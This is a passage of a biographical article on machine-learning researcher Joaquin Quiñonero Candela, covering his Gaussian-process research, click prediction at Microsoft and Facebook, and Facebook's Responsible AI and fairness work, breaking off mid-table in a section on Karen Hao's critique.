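# Joaquin Quiñonero Candela: a career from Gaussian processes to Facebook, LinkedIn and OpenAI

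## Education and early research on uncertainty in predictions

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is a Spanish machine-learning researcher. In the early 2000s he studied how reliably statistical models estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. He then moved into industry, where he led applied machine learning and later Responsible AI work at Facebook, worked on AI fairness at LinkedIn, and joined OpenAI in 2024. His surname appears with a hyphen in his academic papers.

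The months below come from his LinkedIn profile, as reproduced in May 2026 on *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a page on the recruiting site Stackforce.

- April 2001–May 2004: doctoral student, Technical University of Denmark
- May 2004–January 2006: postdoctoral researcher, Max Planck institutes, Tübingen
- February–September 2006: senior research scientist, Fraunhofer FIRST
- January 2007–May 2012: applied researcher, Microsoft
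- January–August 2012: guest lecturer, University of Cambridge
- May 2012–February 2014: engineering manager for advertising, Facebook
- February 2014–April 2018: director of engineering for Applied Machine Learning, Facebook
- April 2018–November 2019: director of the Society and AI Lab, Facebook
- August 2018–February 2022: board member, Partnership on AI
- November 2019–September 2021: technical lead for Responsible AI, Facebook
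- July 2020–March 2024: member of the Spanish government's AI advisory council
- December 2021–June 2023: senior fellow, Belfer Center, Harvard
- February 2022–March 2024: technical fellow for AI, LinkedIn
- March 2024–April 2025: head of Preparedness, OpenAI (by his own account, after a first spell on human-AI interaction)
- April–June 2025: intern on the health team, OpenAI
- June 2025–February 2026: head of recruiting, OpenAI
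- From February 2026: member of technical staff, OpenAI

### From signal processing to machine learning

Quiñonero Candela trained as a telecommunications engineer. His profile lists his degree at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid from 1995 to 2001. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a public conversation about his career, he recalled studying antennas, communication systems and electronics, which had no obvious connection to AI. He came to AI through signal processing. A mobile phone inside a building picks up a signal that has bounced off the walls, and an engineer must model the bouncing to undo the interference. The professor who taught him this was a pioneer of neural networks in Spain and introduced him to them. He found systems that could learn from data "mind blowing" and stayed with the subject.

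He began his doctorate in Denmark and finished it at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, Germany, where he stayed as a postdoctoral researcher. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela* dates the degree to 2004 and lists two advisers, Lars Kai Hansen and Carl Edward Rasmussen. Rasmussen also worked in Tübingen, and the two published a pair of papers in 2005 that extended the thesis. He also worked on subjects other than uncertainty. BibSLEIGH's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela* lists a 2006 conference paper with Neil Lawrence on preserving local distances when a model compresses data. According to his profile, the only source for this post, he also led research projects that year at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German institute for computer architecture and software, on brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine.

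### Training a model, and giving its predictions a variance

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, an engineer gathers examples with known answers, such as 455 records from Boston that each pair 13 measurements with a house price. A computer applies the formula to the examples, measures the gap between its outputs and the true prices, and adjusts the parameters to shrink that gap. The engineer then tests the model on records not used in training, because a flexible formula can overfit, meaning that it fits the training examples closely but fails on new ones.

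A Bayesian model returns a probability distribution for each new input, whereas many other models return a single number. It starts with a prior, which describes the functions that are plausible before any data arrive, and combines it with the data to get a posterior. A Gaussian process is one such prior. Under it, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together.

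Prediction takes three steps. The computer first evaluates the kernel for every pair of the n training inputs and puts the results in an n-by-n matrix K. It adds the noise variance σ², the spread of the measurement errors, along the diagonal. Finally it evaluates the kernel between the new input x′ and each training input, which gives a list of numbers c. With y for the observed outputs and I for the identity matrix, the prediction has

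mean: m(x′) = cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance: v(x′) = k(x′, x′) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is its prior value, k(x′, x′), minus a term for the information that the training inputs provide about the function at x′. Far from all the data, c is close to zero, so the variance stays close to its prior value.

An example with one observation shows this. Let the kernel be exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, and let the observation be y = 1 at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1. Then K + σ² is 1.1. At x = 1 the kernel value is 0.607, so the mean is 0.607/1.1 = 0.55 and the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.1 = 0.67. At x = 3 the kernel value is 0.011, so the variance is almost back to its prior value of 1.

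A model that needs less computation uses a single bump, or basis function, centred on the observation: f(x) = w·exp(−x²/2), where the weight w has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1. The observation moves the weight's mean to 0.91 and cuts its variance to 1/11, or 0.09. Each prediction is the weight times the bump's height at that point, so its mean and variance both shrink towards zero away from the observation.

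| Input x | Mean, both models | Variance, Gaussian process | Variance, one basis function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 |

The two models agree on every mean. The second is most certain at x = 3, where it has no data at all.

### The relevance vector machine

A method that was popular at the time has this defect. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) introduced the method, which predicts with a weighted sum of basis functions, usually one centred on each training example. Each weight has its own prior variance, and training picks the variances that make the observed data most probable. Many of these variances shrink to zero, which removes the corresponding functions and makes prediction faster. The training examples at the centres of the remaining functions are called relevance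 vectors.

Quiñonero Candela's thesis, *Learning with Uncertainty* (2004), showed the drawback of that speed: the model is "more certain about its predictions, the further away from the training data". The thesis also dealt with a related overconfidence in forecasts several steps ahead. A forecaster who feeds each prediction back in as the next input and treats it as exact ignores the accumulating errors. Quiñonero Candela derived equations that carry the uncertainty forward from each step to the next.

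Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, traced the fault to the prior. If a model is built from localized basis functions, its prior rules out variation wherever there is no basis function, before any outputs are observed, and data from elsewhere cannot restore that variation. (The paper's variance formula is for a new noisy measurement, so it falls to the noise level; the table above gives the variance of the function itself, which falls to zero.) Wider basis functions do not solve the problem, because a model with M basis functions can produce only M independent functions and has no freedom left once the data have determined them. The paper shows the same false confidence with basis functions that grow without limit.

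Their remedy, augmentation, adds a basis function centred on the new input each time the model makes a prediction. In the example above, an extra basis function at x = 3 with unit prior variance raises the variance there from 0.00001 to 0.9997. The new weight's prior variance has to be set by hand, and they chose the variance of the observed outputs. Learning it from the data would defeat the purpose, because training tends to delete a function that is too far from the data to explain any of the examples.

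They tested the three models on Boston house prices and on simulated robot-arm data with 2,000 training cases. Lower scores are better on every measure. The log-density score rises when a model assigns low probability to the true value, so it reflects misplaced confidence that squared error does not.

| Test | Relevance vector machine | With augmentation | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, squared error | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.092 |
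| House prices, negative log density | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm, squared error | 0.0043 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 |
| Robot arm, negative log density | −1.216 | −1.330 | −1.745 |

Augmentation significantly improved the log-density score on both datasets. The full Gaussian process improved it far more and cut squared error by a third or more, which suggests that pruning had removed useful structure along with the error bars. The evidence is limited, since the paper used only two datasets and left out other fast approximations. The two researchers bluntly advised against using the relevance vector machine when the predictive variance is needed. They did not recommend their own repair for practical work either, because it needs the whole training set at every prediction and so loses the speed that made the method attractive.

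### Sparse approximations as changed priors

The full Gaussian process may predict better, but it requires inverting the matrix K + σ²I, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n training examples. In 2005, this limited the direct method to a few thousand examples. Researchers had proposed many faster approximations, each with its own derivation, and it was hard to tell how they were related. In *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) put most of them into one framework.

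The scheme adds m inducing variables, which are the function's values at m chosen inputs, with m much smaller than n. It assumes that the training and test values are related only through these variables. This reduces the number of operations to the order of nm². For n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is about 10⁸ operations instead of 10¹².

Earlier papers had mostly presented such methods as approximate calculations on the correct model. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen turned this around and read each one as "exact inference with an approximated prior". The calculation is exact, and the shortcut lies in a changed assumption about which functions are plausible. A user can then look at that assumption directly and ask whether it makes sense. Four methods differ only in what they assume once the inducing variables are known:

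| Method | Training values | Test values | A true Gaussian process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of regressors (SoR) | no remaining variance | no remaining variance | yes, with only m degrees of freedom |
| Deterministic training conditional (DTC) | no remaining variance | exact | no |
| Fully independent training conditional (FITC) | correct variances, no remaining correlation | exact | only if test values are independent too |
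| Partially independent training conditional (PITC) | correlated within blocks, independent between them | exact | no |

The one-bump model in the worked example is SoR with a single inducing input at x = 0. DTC keeps SoR's means but restores the test value's own prior variance, which brings the predictive variance at x = 1 back up from 0.03 to 0.67. DTC is not strictly a Gaussian process, because the covariance between two points depends on whether they count as training or test points. The relevance vector machine is also a Gaussian process with finitely many degrees of freedom, and it is overconfident for the same reason as SoR.

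Because all four methods require the same computation to leading order, the paper advised against those with the crudest assumptions, SoR and, more mildly, DTC. It favoured PITC with carefully chosen inducing inputs. This ranking was theoretical, based on closeness to the full Gaussian process. The paper gave no complete algorithms and noted that the ranking might differ on particular datasets. Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and Williams (2007) used the same scheme in a book chapter, *Approximation Methods for Gaussian Process Regression*.

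Later researchers kept the vocabulary but revised the approach. The inducing inputs were usually chosen to make the data most probable under the modified model, but *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees a model tuned this way stays faithful to the original. In 2009 Titsias approximated the posterior instead of modifying the prior. His variational method maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data under the exact model, so the inducing inputs are chosen only to bring the approximation closer to that model. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes this as the basis of today's approach. A 2013 version processes the data in small batches. *A Partitioned Sparse Variational Gaussian Process for Fast, Distributed Spatial Modeling* (2025) builds on that version and still cites the 2005 paper for the inducing points.

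Titsias's variational method succeeded even though, in standard regression with the same inducing inputs and settings, it gives exactly the same predictions as DTC, one of the two methods that the 2005 unifying paper had warned against. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) uses the 2005 paper's terms to explain how. The predictive distribution of Titsias's method is less accurate than FITC's, but its training objective contains an extra term that guards against overfitting when the inducing inputs are tuned. A ranking of priors alone could not show that advantage. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (2016) also found that FITC and the variational method behave differently in practice despite their superficial similarity. *A Unifying Framework for Gaussian Process Pseudo-Point Approximations using Power Expectation Propagation* (2016) calls the 2005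 paper a "seminal review" and offers a second unification, based on the method of inference.

### When the data change

All of this work assumes that a model's training examples come from the same source as the examples it is later used on. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), which Quiñonero Candela edited with Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence, collects research on what happens when the sources differ. The preface gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. When the book came out, Quiñonero Candela was at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he worked on a Bayesian model of ad clicks.

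Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, p(x, y), differs between training and use. In the simpler case of covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, and the relation between input and output, p(y|x), stays the same. Amos Storkey's opening chapter describes several other cases, including a change in how common each output is and biased selection of the training sample.

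A model that has captured the true relation between inputs and outputs still predicts well under covariate shift, but one that is too simple can fail. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and an engineer fits a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line, y = x − 1/6, does well on that range, but at x = 2.5 it predicts 2.33, while the true value is 6.25.

In their chapter, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira describe a correction that weights each training example by how much more common its input is in use than in training. This removes the bias as the sample grows. With limited data, the weights make the estimates less stable, so Kanamori and Shimodaira also give a criterion for how far to apply them. Weighting cannot correct the straight line above, because no training input is near 2.5.

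A Gaussian process offers some protection here because its variance rises as inputs move away from the training data. But if the relation between inputs and outputs changes, the variance near the training data stays as low as before, because its formula contains the inputs and the noise level but none of the observed outputs.

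## Predicting ad clicks at Microsoft and spreading machine learning through Facebook, 2007–2018

Quiñonero Candela joined Microsoft in 2007. In the 2025 OpenAI conversation he described its research laboratory in Cambridge as a bridge into industry, because a researcher there could stay a researcher and still see products up close. When Microsoft launched its search engine Bing in 2009, he began working with the Bing team to make ads more relevant. He became a manager that summer and remembers it as traumatic, because he suddenly had to set plans and coach and hire people without knowing how.

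Microsoft ran an internal contest for the most accurate click predictor that could handle Bing's traffic. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues entered adPredictor, which they described in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2010). It tied for first place in one round and won the next, and by the end of summer 2009 it had replaced Bing's previous predictor.

### What a click prediction decides

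Advertisers on a search engine pay only when somebody clicks. The engine therefore ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click, which is the revenue it expects from showing the ad once. Each advertiser then pays the lowest price per click that would have kept its place. The slides for a 2010 talk, *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* by Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues (posted in 2016), give a simplified example:

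| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click probability | Rank score | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 10% | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| B | $2.00 | 4% | $0.08 | $1.25 |
| C | $0.10 | 50% | $0.05 | $0.05 |

Ad A's advertiser pays $0.80 because $0.80 × 10% equals ad B's score of $0.08. If the model had put ad B's click probability at 6%, B would have scored $0.12 and taken the top position, and its advertiser would have paid $1.67. A small error in a probability can change both what people see and what advertisers pay, so the team wanted calibrated predictions, meaning that ads with a predicted click rate of 2% get clicked 2% of the time.

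### How adPredictor worked

The model describes each showing of an ad, called an impression, by a long list of yes-or-no features: which ad it is, where it stands on the page, how closely the search matched the advertiser's keywords, and many more. Only a few features are "on" for any one impression. Every feature has a weight, and the model keeps a mean μ and a variance σ² for each weight, in the same Bayesian spirit as Quiñonero Candela's doctoral work. To predict, it adds up the means and variances of the active weights and computes

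P(click) = Φ( Σμ / √(β² + Σσ²) )

where β² is the noise variance and Φ is the probit function, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point.

Suppose the means of the active weights sum to −1.8, their variances sum to 0.44, and the noise variance is 1. The total variance is 1.44, and its square root is 1.2, so the predicted click probability is Φ(−1.8/1.2) = Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%. If the weights were known exactly, it would be Φ(−1.8), or 3.6%. Uncertainty about the weights nearly doubles the estimate because the click probability rises to 12.8% when their sum is one standard deviation above −1.8, but falls only to 0.7% when it is one standard deviation below.

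After each impression the model updates every active weight without revisiting old data. The exact posterior has no simple form, so the model replaces it with a separate bell curve for each weight. A click raises a weight's mean by (σ²/S)·φ(t)/Φ(t), and the lack of a click lowers it by (σ²/S)·φ(t)/Φ(−t), where S is the square root in the formula, t is Σμ/S and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In the example, the 0.44 might consist of 0.40 for an ad that Bing has rarely shown and 0.04 for a familiar position on the page.

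| | Change in the ad's mean weight | Change in the position's mean weight | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a click | +0.65 | +0.06 | 17% |
| After no click | −0.05 | −0.005 | 6.0% |

The ad's weight moves ten times as far as the position's because its estimate is ten times as uncertain. A click also moves both weights much further than a non-click, because a click was less expected. Engineers using other online methods often have to tune such step sizes by hand.

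Updating the weights jointly also mattered. The slides compare adPredictor with naive Bayes, a simpler method that learns each feature's effect separately and so counts the same evidence twice when features overlap. Engineers can rescale naive Bayes's outputs to match observed click rates, but rescaling doesn't correct mistakes in the order of the ads.

Quiñonero Candela had edited a book about the problem of changing data, and he met it again here. The predictions determine which ads people see, so they also determine which examples the model learns from. An ad with 3 clicks from 12 impressions has a lower average (25%) than one with 30 from 100 (30%), yet it could easily be the better ad. An engine that always picks the ad with the higher average will never collect the data needed to tell. The variances show where another trial would be informative.

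They also gave the team a way to deal with changes in people's tastes. *Event prediction in dynamic environments* (2011), by Graepel, Candela and colleagues, describes a method that increases the uncertainty about a weight as time passes, so that newer clicks count for more. Microsoft had applied to patent the method in January 2010.

Bing used adPredictor for all its search ads, at tens of millions of impressions an hour. *PBODL*, a later paper on the Chinese company Tencent's advertising system, reports that Bayesian neural networks predicted clicks better than adPredictor on both public and company data.

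### Asking what a different ad system would have done

By December 2010, Quiñonero Candela had moved from Microsoft's research laboratory to its advertising business. The programme for a workshop that month, which Microsoft (2016) later posted, lists him under adCenter. He and colleagues in advertising and research worked on the problem that a more accurate predictor does not always make a better ad system. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* by Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) sets out their answer.

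The paper begins with a misleading pattern in Bing's data. Across 4,000 result pages, people clicked the second ad 7.5% of the time when the model rated the ad above it highly, and 6.2% when it did not. A strong top ad therefore seemed to increase clicks on the ad below it. But when the pages were split by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the difference reversed in both groups. Under a strong top ad, weak second ads were clicked 4.8% of the time rather than 5.1%, and strong ones 15.6% rather than 18.1%. The likely reason is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad, which hides the competition between the two.

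An engineer might make the click model more accurate by adding this competition to it. The model would then predict fewer clicks on second ads in shopping searches, and fewer of those ads would clear the reserve, the minimum score for a prominent spot. Bottou and colleagues judged that Bing would probably lose clicks and money as a result, though they could not confirm this from the data.

The usual way to find out is a controlled experiment, in which some users get the new system and the rest keep the old one. This requires a finished version of every candidate and typically takes a couple of months. The alternative in the paper is to add a little randomness to the live system once, record it, and reuse the records for many questions. For example, an engine might choose between a low and a high reserve by coin toss and get 0.30 clicks per page with the low one and 0.20 with the high one.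 To estimate the result of using the low reserve on 80% of pages without running that system, an analyst weights the low-reserve pages by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.28 clicks per page.

This is the same reweighting that statisticians use for covariate shift. But here the engineers chose the odds themselves, so they know the weights exactly and no hidden cause can bias the comparison.

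On Bing, the team multiplied the reserves by a random factor that averaged 1 and mostly lay between about half and 1.7. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and estimated how the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue would change at other reserve levels. To check the method, they served a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

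The method fails for changes far outside the range of the random factor, where a few pages get very large weights and dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues dropped those pages and widened the error bars to cover whatever they might have contributed. The error bars have two parts, so engineers can tell whether they need more data or more varied randomness.

The estimates also assume that users and advertisers do not change their behavior, a limit that is harder to remove. In practice, people who see too many poor ads learn to ignore them or leave. The paper warns that a search engine can easily raise revenue at the expense of user satisfaction, and recommends tracking other measures too, such as human ratings of ad relevance. It also gives a method for estimating the long-run effects of small changes.

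### The move to Facebook

Quiñonero Candela had left Microsoft by the time the paper appeared. In March 2012 he visited a friend at Facebook's headquarters, according to Hao (2021), *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, a profile based partly on interviews with him. There he watched a single engineer make a major update to the website, which would have needed many approvals at Microsoft. Within a week he had interviewed and signed an offer. Facebook was about to go public and wanted more advertising revenue, and he was soon managing a team much like his old one.

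*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), which he co-wrote, describes the model that came out of this work. Facebook then had more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. The model has two stages:

1. A set of boosted decision trees sorts each impression. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the user and the ad until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. "Boosted" means that engineers train the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by those before it.
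2. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, takes the leaves as its inputs. If an impression lands in the second of three leaves in one tree and the first of two in another, the regression receives the list 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

The trees find useful combinations of facts, and the regression learns how much each combination matters. The regression's input has the same yes-or-no form as adPredictor's, but an ordinary logistic regression stores a single value for each weight, without a variance.

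The team measured error by normalized entropy, which is the model's average log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall click rate. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to what actually happened. The division is needed because rare clicks lower the log loss even of a model with no skill. Always predicting the average gives a loss of 0.098 when 2% of impressions lead to clicks and 0.056 when 1% do. The combined model's error was more than 3% lower than that of either trees alone or logistic regression alone, a large gain at Facebook's scale. The choice of features mattered most, and those recording the past behaviour of the user or the ad mattered far more than the rest. Fresher data and better learning rates added little.

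If good features matter most and nobody knows in advance which ones are good, it helps to try many quickly. According to Hao, Facebook's engineers had needed six to eight weeks to build, train and test a new model. Within a year of Quiñonero Candela's arrival, they needed one week. The news feed team then asked for the same techniques to predict which posts a person would like or share.

### Applied Machine Learning and FBLearner Flow

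Facebook's leaders set up two AI groups. Facebook AI Research (FAIR), headed by the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun from December 2013, did basic research. Applied Machine Learning (AML), under Quiñonero Candela, put the results into products. The sources disagree about when AML began. Hao dates Quiñonero Candela's appointment to about March 2014, and his own profile gives February 2014, but Higginbotham (2016), in *Inside Facebook's Biggest Artificial Intelligence Project Ever*, calls the group newly created and dates it to September 2015.

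In early 2016 FAIR had about 50 researchers and AML about 100 staff. Quiñonero Candela told Higginbotham that he had designed the arrangement in reaction to Microsoft, where a new algorithm tended to stay within the team that invented it. He wanted AI to become like Facebook's storage and networks, which engineers used without thinking about them. The results included Facebook's own translation system, which replaced Microsoft's and handled two billion feed items a day, and automatic descriptions of photos for blind users.

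The main tool for spreading the methods was FBLearner Flow, an internal platform that Facebook began building in late 2014. Facebook's *Introducing FBLearner Flow*, an engineering post from May 2016, explains how it works. A specialist writes a "workflow" once, for example one that splits a table of data into training and test sets, trains a decision tree, measures its errors and makes predictions. The specialist also states what kind of input each step needs. From this the platform:

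- builds a form, so that another engineer can run the workflow on new data without writing any code for the interface
- works out which steps depend on each other and runs the rest at the same time on different machines
- stores every run, so that engineers can search old experiments, compare them and start variations

Fewer than 150 people had written workflows, but more than 25% of Facebook's engineers used the platform, and it had trained over a million models. Hao repeats the last two figures. The model count is a count of training runs, most of which were probably experiments, since the post says an engineer may need hundreds of attempts to find one useful feature. Later in 2016, Facebook's *New experiences with AI* reported that nearly 70% of users were not AI experts.

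Hao credits Quiñonero Candela with building the platform, but a group built it. The Next Platform attributes the May 2016 post to Jeffrey Dunn, another former Microsoft click-prediction engineer. Outside the company, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, was also skeptical. He told Higginbotham that large companies kept making the mistake of building a general platform, only to discover that each application needed something different. Facebook's usage figures show that its engineers did adopt the platform, but give little indication of how much the products improved.

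### The engagement test

With so many new models, Facebook needed a routine for deciding which to release. Krishna Gade, who managed engineers on the news feed from 2016 to 2018, described it to Hao. A team trained a model on FBLearner Flow, tried it on a small share of users and measured the change in engagement, such as likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, the team discarded the model. Otherwise it released the model and kept monitoring it. Every few days, Gade's engineers got an alert that likes or comments were down.

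Models for catching prohibited posts went through the same test as models for ranking. A filter could therefore remove prohibited posts accurately and still fail the test if people had been responding to those posts. The test also counted an angry comment the same as a friendly one. Bottou and colleagues had recommended separate measures of user satisfaction for cases like this, where the number that is easy to raise is only part of what matters.

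Quiñonero Candela was only partly responsible for the spread of machine learning through Facebook. Hao writes that he created some of the company's first algorithms for tailoring content to users and then spread them through the company. But Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Higginbotham that Facebook had first tried machine learning on the news feed in 2006, six years before Quiñonero Candela arrived. The feed also had its own managers. Facebook's *9 Quick Qs With the New Chief of News Feed, John Hegeman* (2018) names Adam Mosseri as its long-time head and Hegeman as his successor. Product teams had their own specialists too. Jerome Pesenti, a later head of AI at Facebook, says in Turck's *Facebook as an AI company* that more machine-learning engineers worked outside his group than in it.

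Quiñonero Candela's teams built the ad models, the methods that the feed team borrowed, and a platform that made it easy to train a model for any measurable goal. The people who ran the product and, above them, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were responsible for choosing engagement as the feed's goal. Hao describes Zuckerberg as driven by growth. AML was still involved, however. Quiñonero Candela told Hao that for a couple of years he sat a few steps from Zuckerberg's desk, and Facebook promoted its AI work, like the feed, in terms of engagement. Higginbotham reports, for example, that its automatic video captions had raised likes and shares by 15% and viewing time by 40%.

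## Responsible AI at Facebook and fairness at LinkedIn, 2018–2024

In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had secretly collected the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Quiñonero Candela was due to speak at a conference that week about AI, ethics and privacy. He told Hao he considered cancelling, but he went, and began by saying he had just had his hardest five days at the company. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, then asked him to start a team to examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society.

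The Society and AI Lab began in April 2018 with five people. Its early ideas went well beyond bias and included detecting comments expressing extreme views and hiding them by default, with an option to reveal them. Members hoped that the lab would eventually review AI projects across the company and stop those that broke its guidelines. Former employees told Hao that the lab got few resources at first because its work did nothing for growth.

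On 20 September 2018, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since the lab began. Three weeks earlier, Trump had accused technology companies of bias against conservatives and spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. Zuckerberg wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderate content. Bias became the lab's top priority, and its budget and staff grew.

But the lab had worked on bias before the meeting. Isabel Kloumann, one of the five founders, had brought an early tool for measuring it, and Facebook announced the tool, Fairness Flow, that May. According to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*, engineers first used Fairness Flow on the algorithm that recommends jobs, comparing men with women and people under 40 with those over 40. Facebook did not say whether they had found any bias.

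The lab later merged with a privacy team to form Responsible AI. Quiñonero Candela was the technical lead, and Rachad Alao was the engineering director.

### Fairness Flow

A model can work well on average but badly for one group. In a September 2020 interview on the podcast Gradient Dissent, titled *Joaquin Candela — Definitions of Fairness*, Quiñonero Candela said that he hated averages. He advised engineers to look at the group for which a new model works worst and ask whether they would still launch it.

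Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021) explains how the tool makes this comparison. An engineer supplies the model's predictions, the correct answers (labels), the group each example belongs to, and weights that correct for uneven sampling. The tool then splits the data by group and compares:

- how many examples there are from each group
- how accurately the model classifies or ranks them
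- whether its predictions are systematically too high or too low for any group

It produces a report with measures of statistical confidence, or stores the results so engineers can track them over time. A gap between groups gives engineers a reason to investigate, but does not prove that a model is unfair.

Many of the labels are made by people, who can also be biased, so the tool also compares ordinary labellers' decisions with those of experts. In a hypothetical case where 10% of each group's posts break the rules, labellers wrongly flag 16% of group A's acceptable posts and miss 16% of its prohibited ones, compared with 7% and 31% for group B. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how hard the posts are to judge from how strict the labellers are. Here it shows that both groups' posts are equally hard to judge, but that labellers flag A's posts once they seem 10%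 likely to break the rules and B's only at 23%.

Hao reports that Fairness Flow's guidelines list four definitions of fairness, and she gives two as examples: equal accuracy for every group, and a minimum accuracy for every group. Facebook's public description does not list the four. On the podcast, Quiñonero Candela described three:

- **Minimum quality of service:** the model works well enough for everyone, even if it works better for some.
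- **Equality:** the model holds everyone to the same standard.
- **Equity:** groups with a history of disadvantage get extra attention.

He said that engineers should raise the choice between them but leave the decision to others, such as policy experts and local staff. His example was an Indian election, during which Facebook had too few reviewers to read every post, so a model picked out posts on civic issues for them. If its scores were too high for one language, posts in that language would get more than their share of reviewers. The team had no data on caste or religion, so it compared languages and regions instead. It chose equality, so the scores had to be calibrated, like Bing's click predictions, but within each language. A post with a score of 0.6 had to have about a 60% chance of being about a civic issue, whatever its language.

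Facebook called the use of Fairness Flow "currently optional" and said it wanted to require fairness assessments eventually. Hao found that no product team had to use it and that pay still depended on engagement and growth. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London said that the tool checks a model against the world as it is. A model that shows ads for technology jobs mostly to men could pass if mostly men click on them.

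### Equal treatment and equal removals

The choice of definition matters most when groups behave differently. Suppose two groups post 1,000 items each, of which 100 are false in group A and 50 in group B. A detector catches 80% of the false items in each group and removes no true ones. It treats the items equally, but it removes twice as many from group A. Equal removals would require either leaving more false items up or taking true ones down:

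| Rule | Removed from A | False items left in A | Removed from B | True items removed from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat items equally | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Remove 40 from each | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Remove 80 from each | 80 | 20 | 80 | at least 30 |

Responsible AI's guidance favoured the first rule. According to Hao, its case study said that if conservatives post a larger share of misinformation, a fair model flags a larger share of their posts, and the same goes for liberals. Members of the team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global public policy, took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that team members had blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and had demanded a change that would have made it useless.

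That account comes from one unnamed researcher. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such behaviour, but declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. *MIT Technology Review* also corrected a line suggesting Kaplan had used Fairness Flow, and many of the disputes came before Facebook adopted the tool. If the researcher is right, the policy staff could stop a model, but Responsible AI could only advise.

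*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which Quiñonero Candela co-authored, gives the general argument for treating items equally. It separates the fairness of a product's goals, rules and implementation. The people responsible for the product and its rules decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and engineers check that the system follows that decision. If leaving up a prohibited post is c times as bad as removing an acceptable one, the system should remove a post when the probability that it breaks the rules exceeds 1/(1 + c). For example, if removing an acceptable post is ten times as bad as leaving up a prohibited one, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%.

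The formula does not depend on how many prohibited posts a group produces, so if mistakes are equally bad for both groups, both should face the same threshold. A shared threshold usually leads to different catch rates, so the equal 80% in the example is a simplification.

Bakalar and colleagues also explain why they do not force error rates to match. Suppose a detector misses 20 of a group's 100 prohibited posts. If members of the group add 100 blatant violations and the detector catches them all, the miss rate falls from 20% to 10%. To bring it back to 20%, the detector would have to let 40 of the 200 posts through.

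Equal thresholds can still be unfair if the labels are biased. If fact-checkers wrongly mark more of group A's posts as false, the count of 100 is biased, and a detector trained on those labels will repeat the mistake. Concern about political bias in the labels is therefore reasonable, but equalizing removals would not correct the labels.

### Hao's argument and the replies

Hao's article appeared on 11 March 2021. She argued that the team's work on bias, whatever its merits, was "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and polarization.

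Her argument starts from the claim that ranking posts by engagement spreads harmful ones. Quiñonero Candela explained on the podcast that the news feed gave points to each predicted click, comment or share and ranked posts by the total. Suppose a click is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A political post that makes people angry, with chances of 15% and 4%, scores 0.55 and appears higher. Hao cites several pieces of evidence that this happened on a large scale:

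| Evidence | Source | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups | Internal presentation from 2016, seen by the *Wall Street Journal* | Concerns suggested groups, not feed ranking; some people might have joined anyway |
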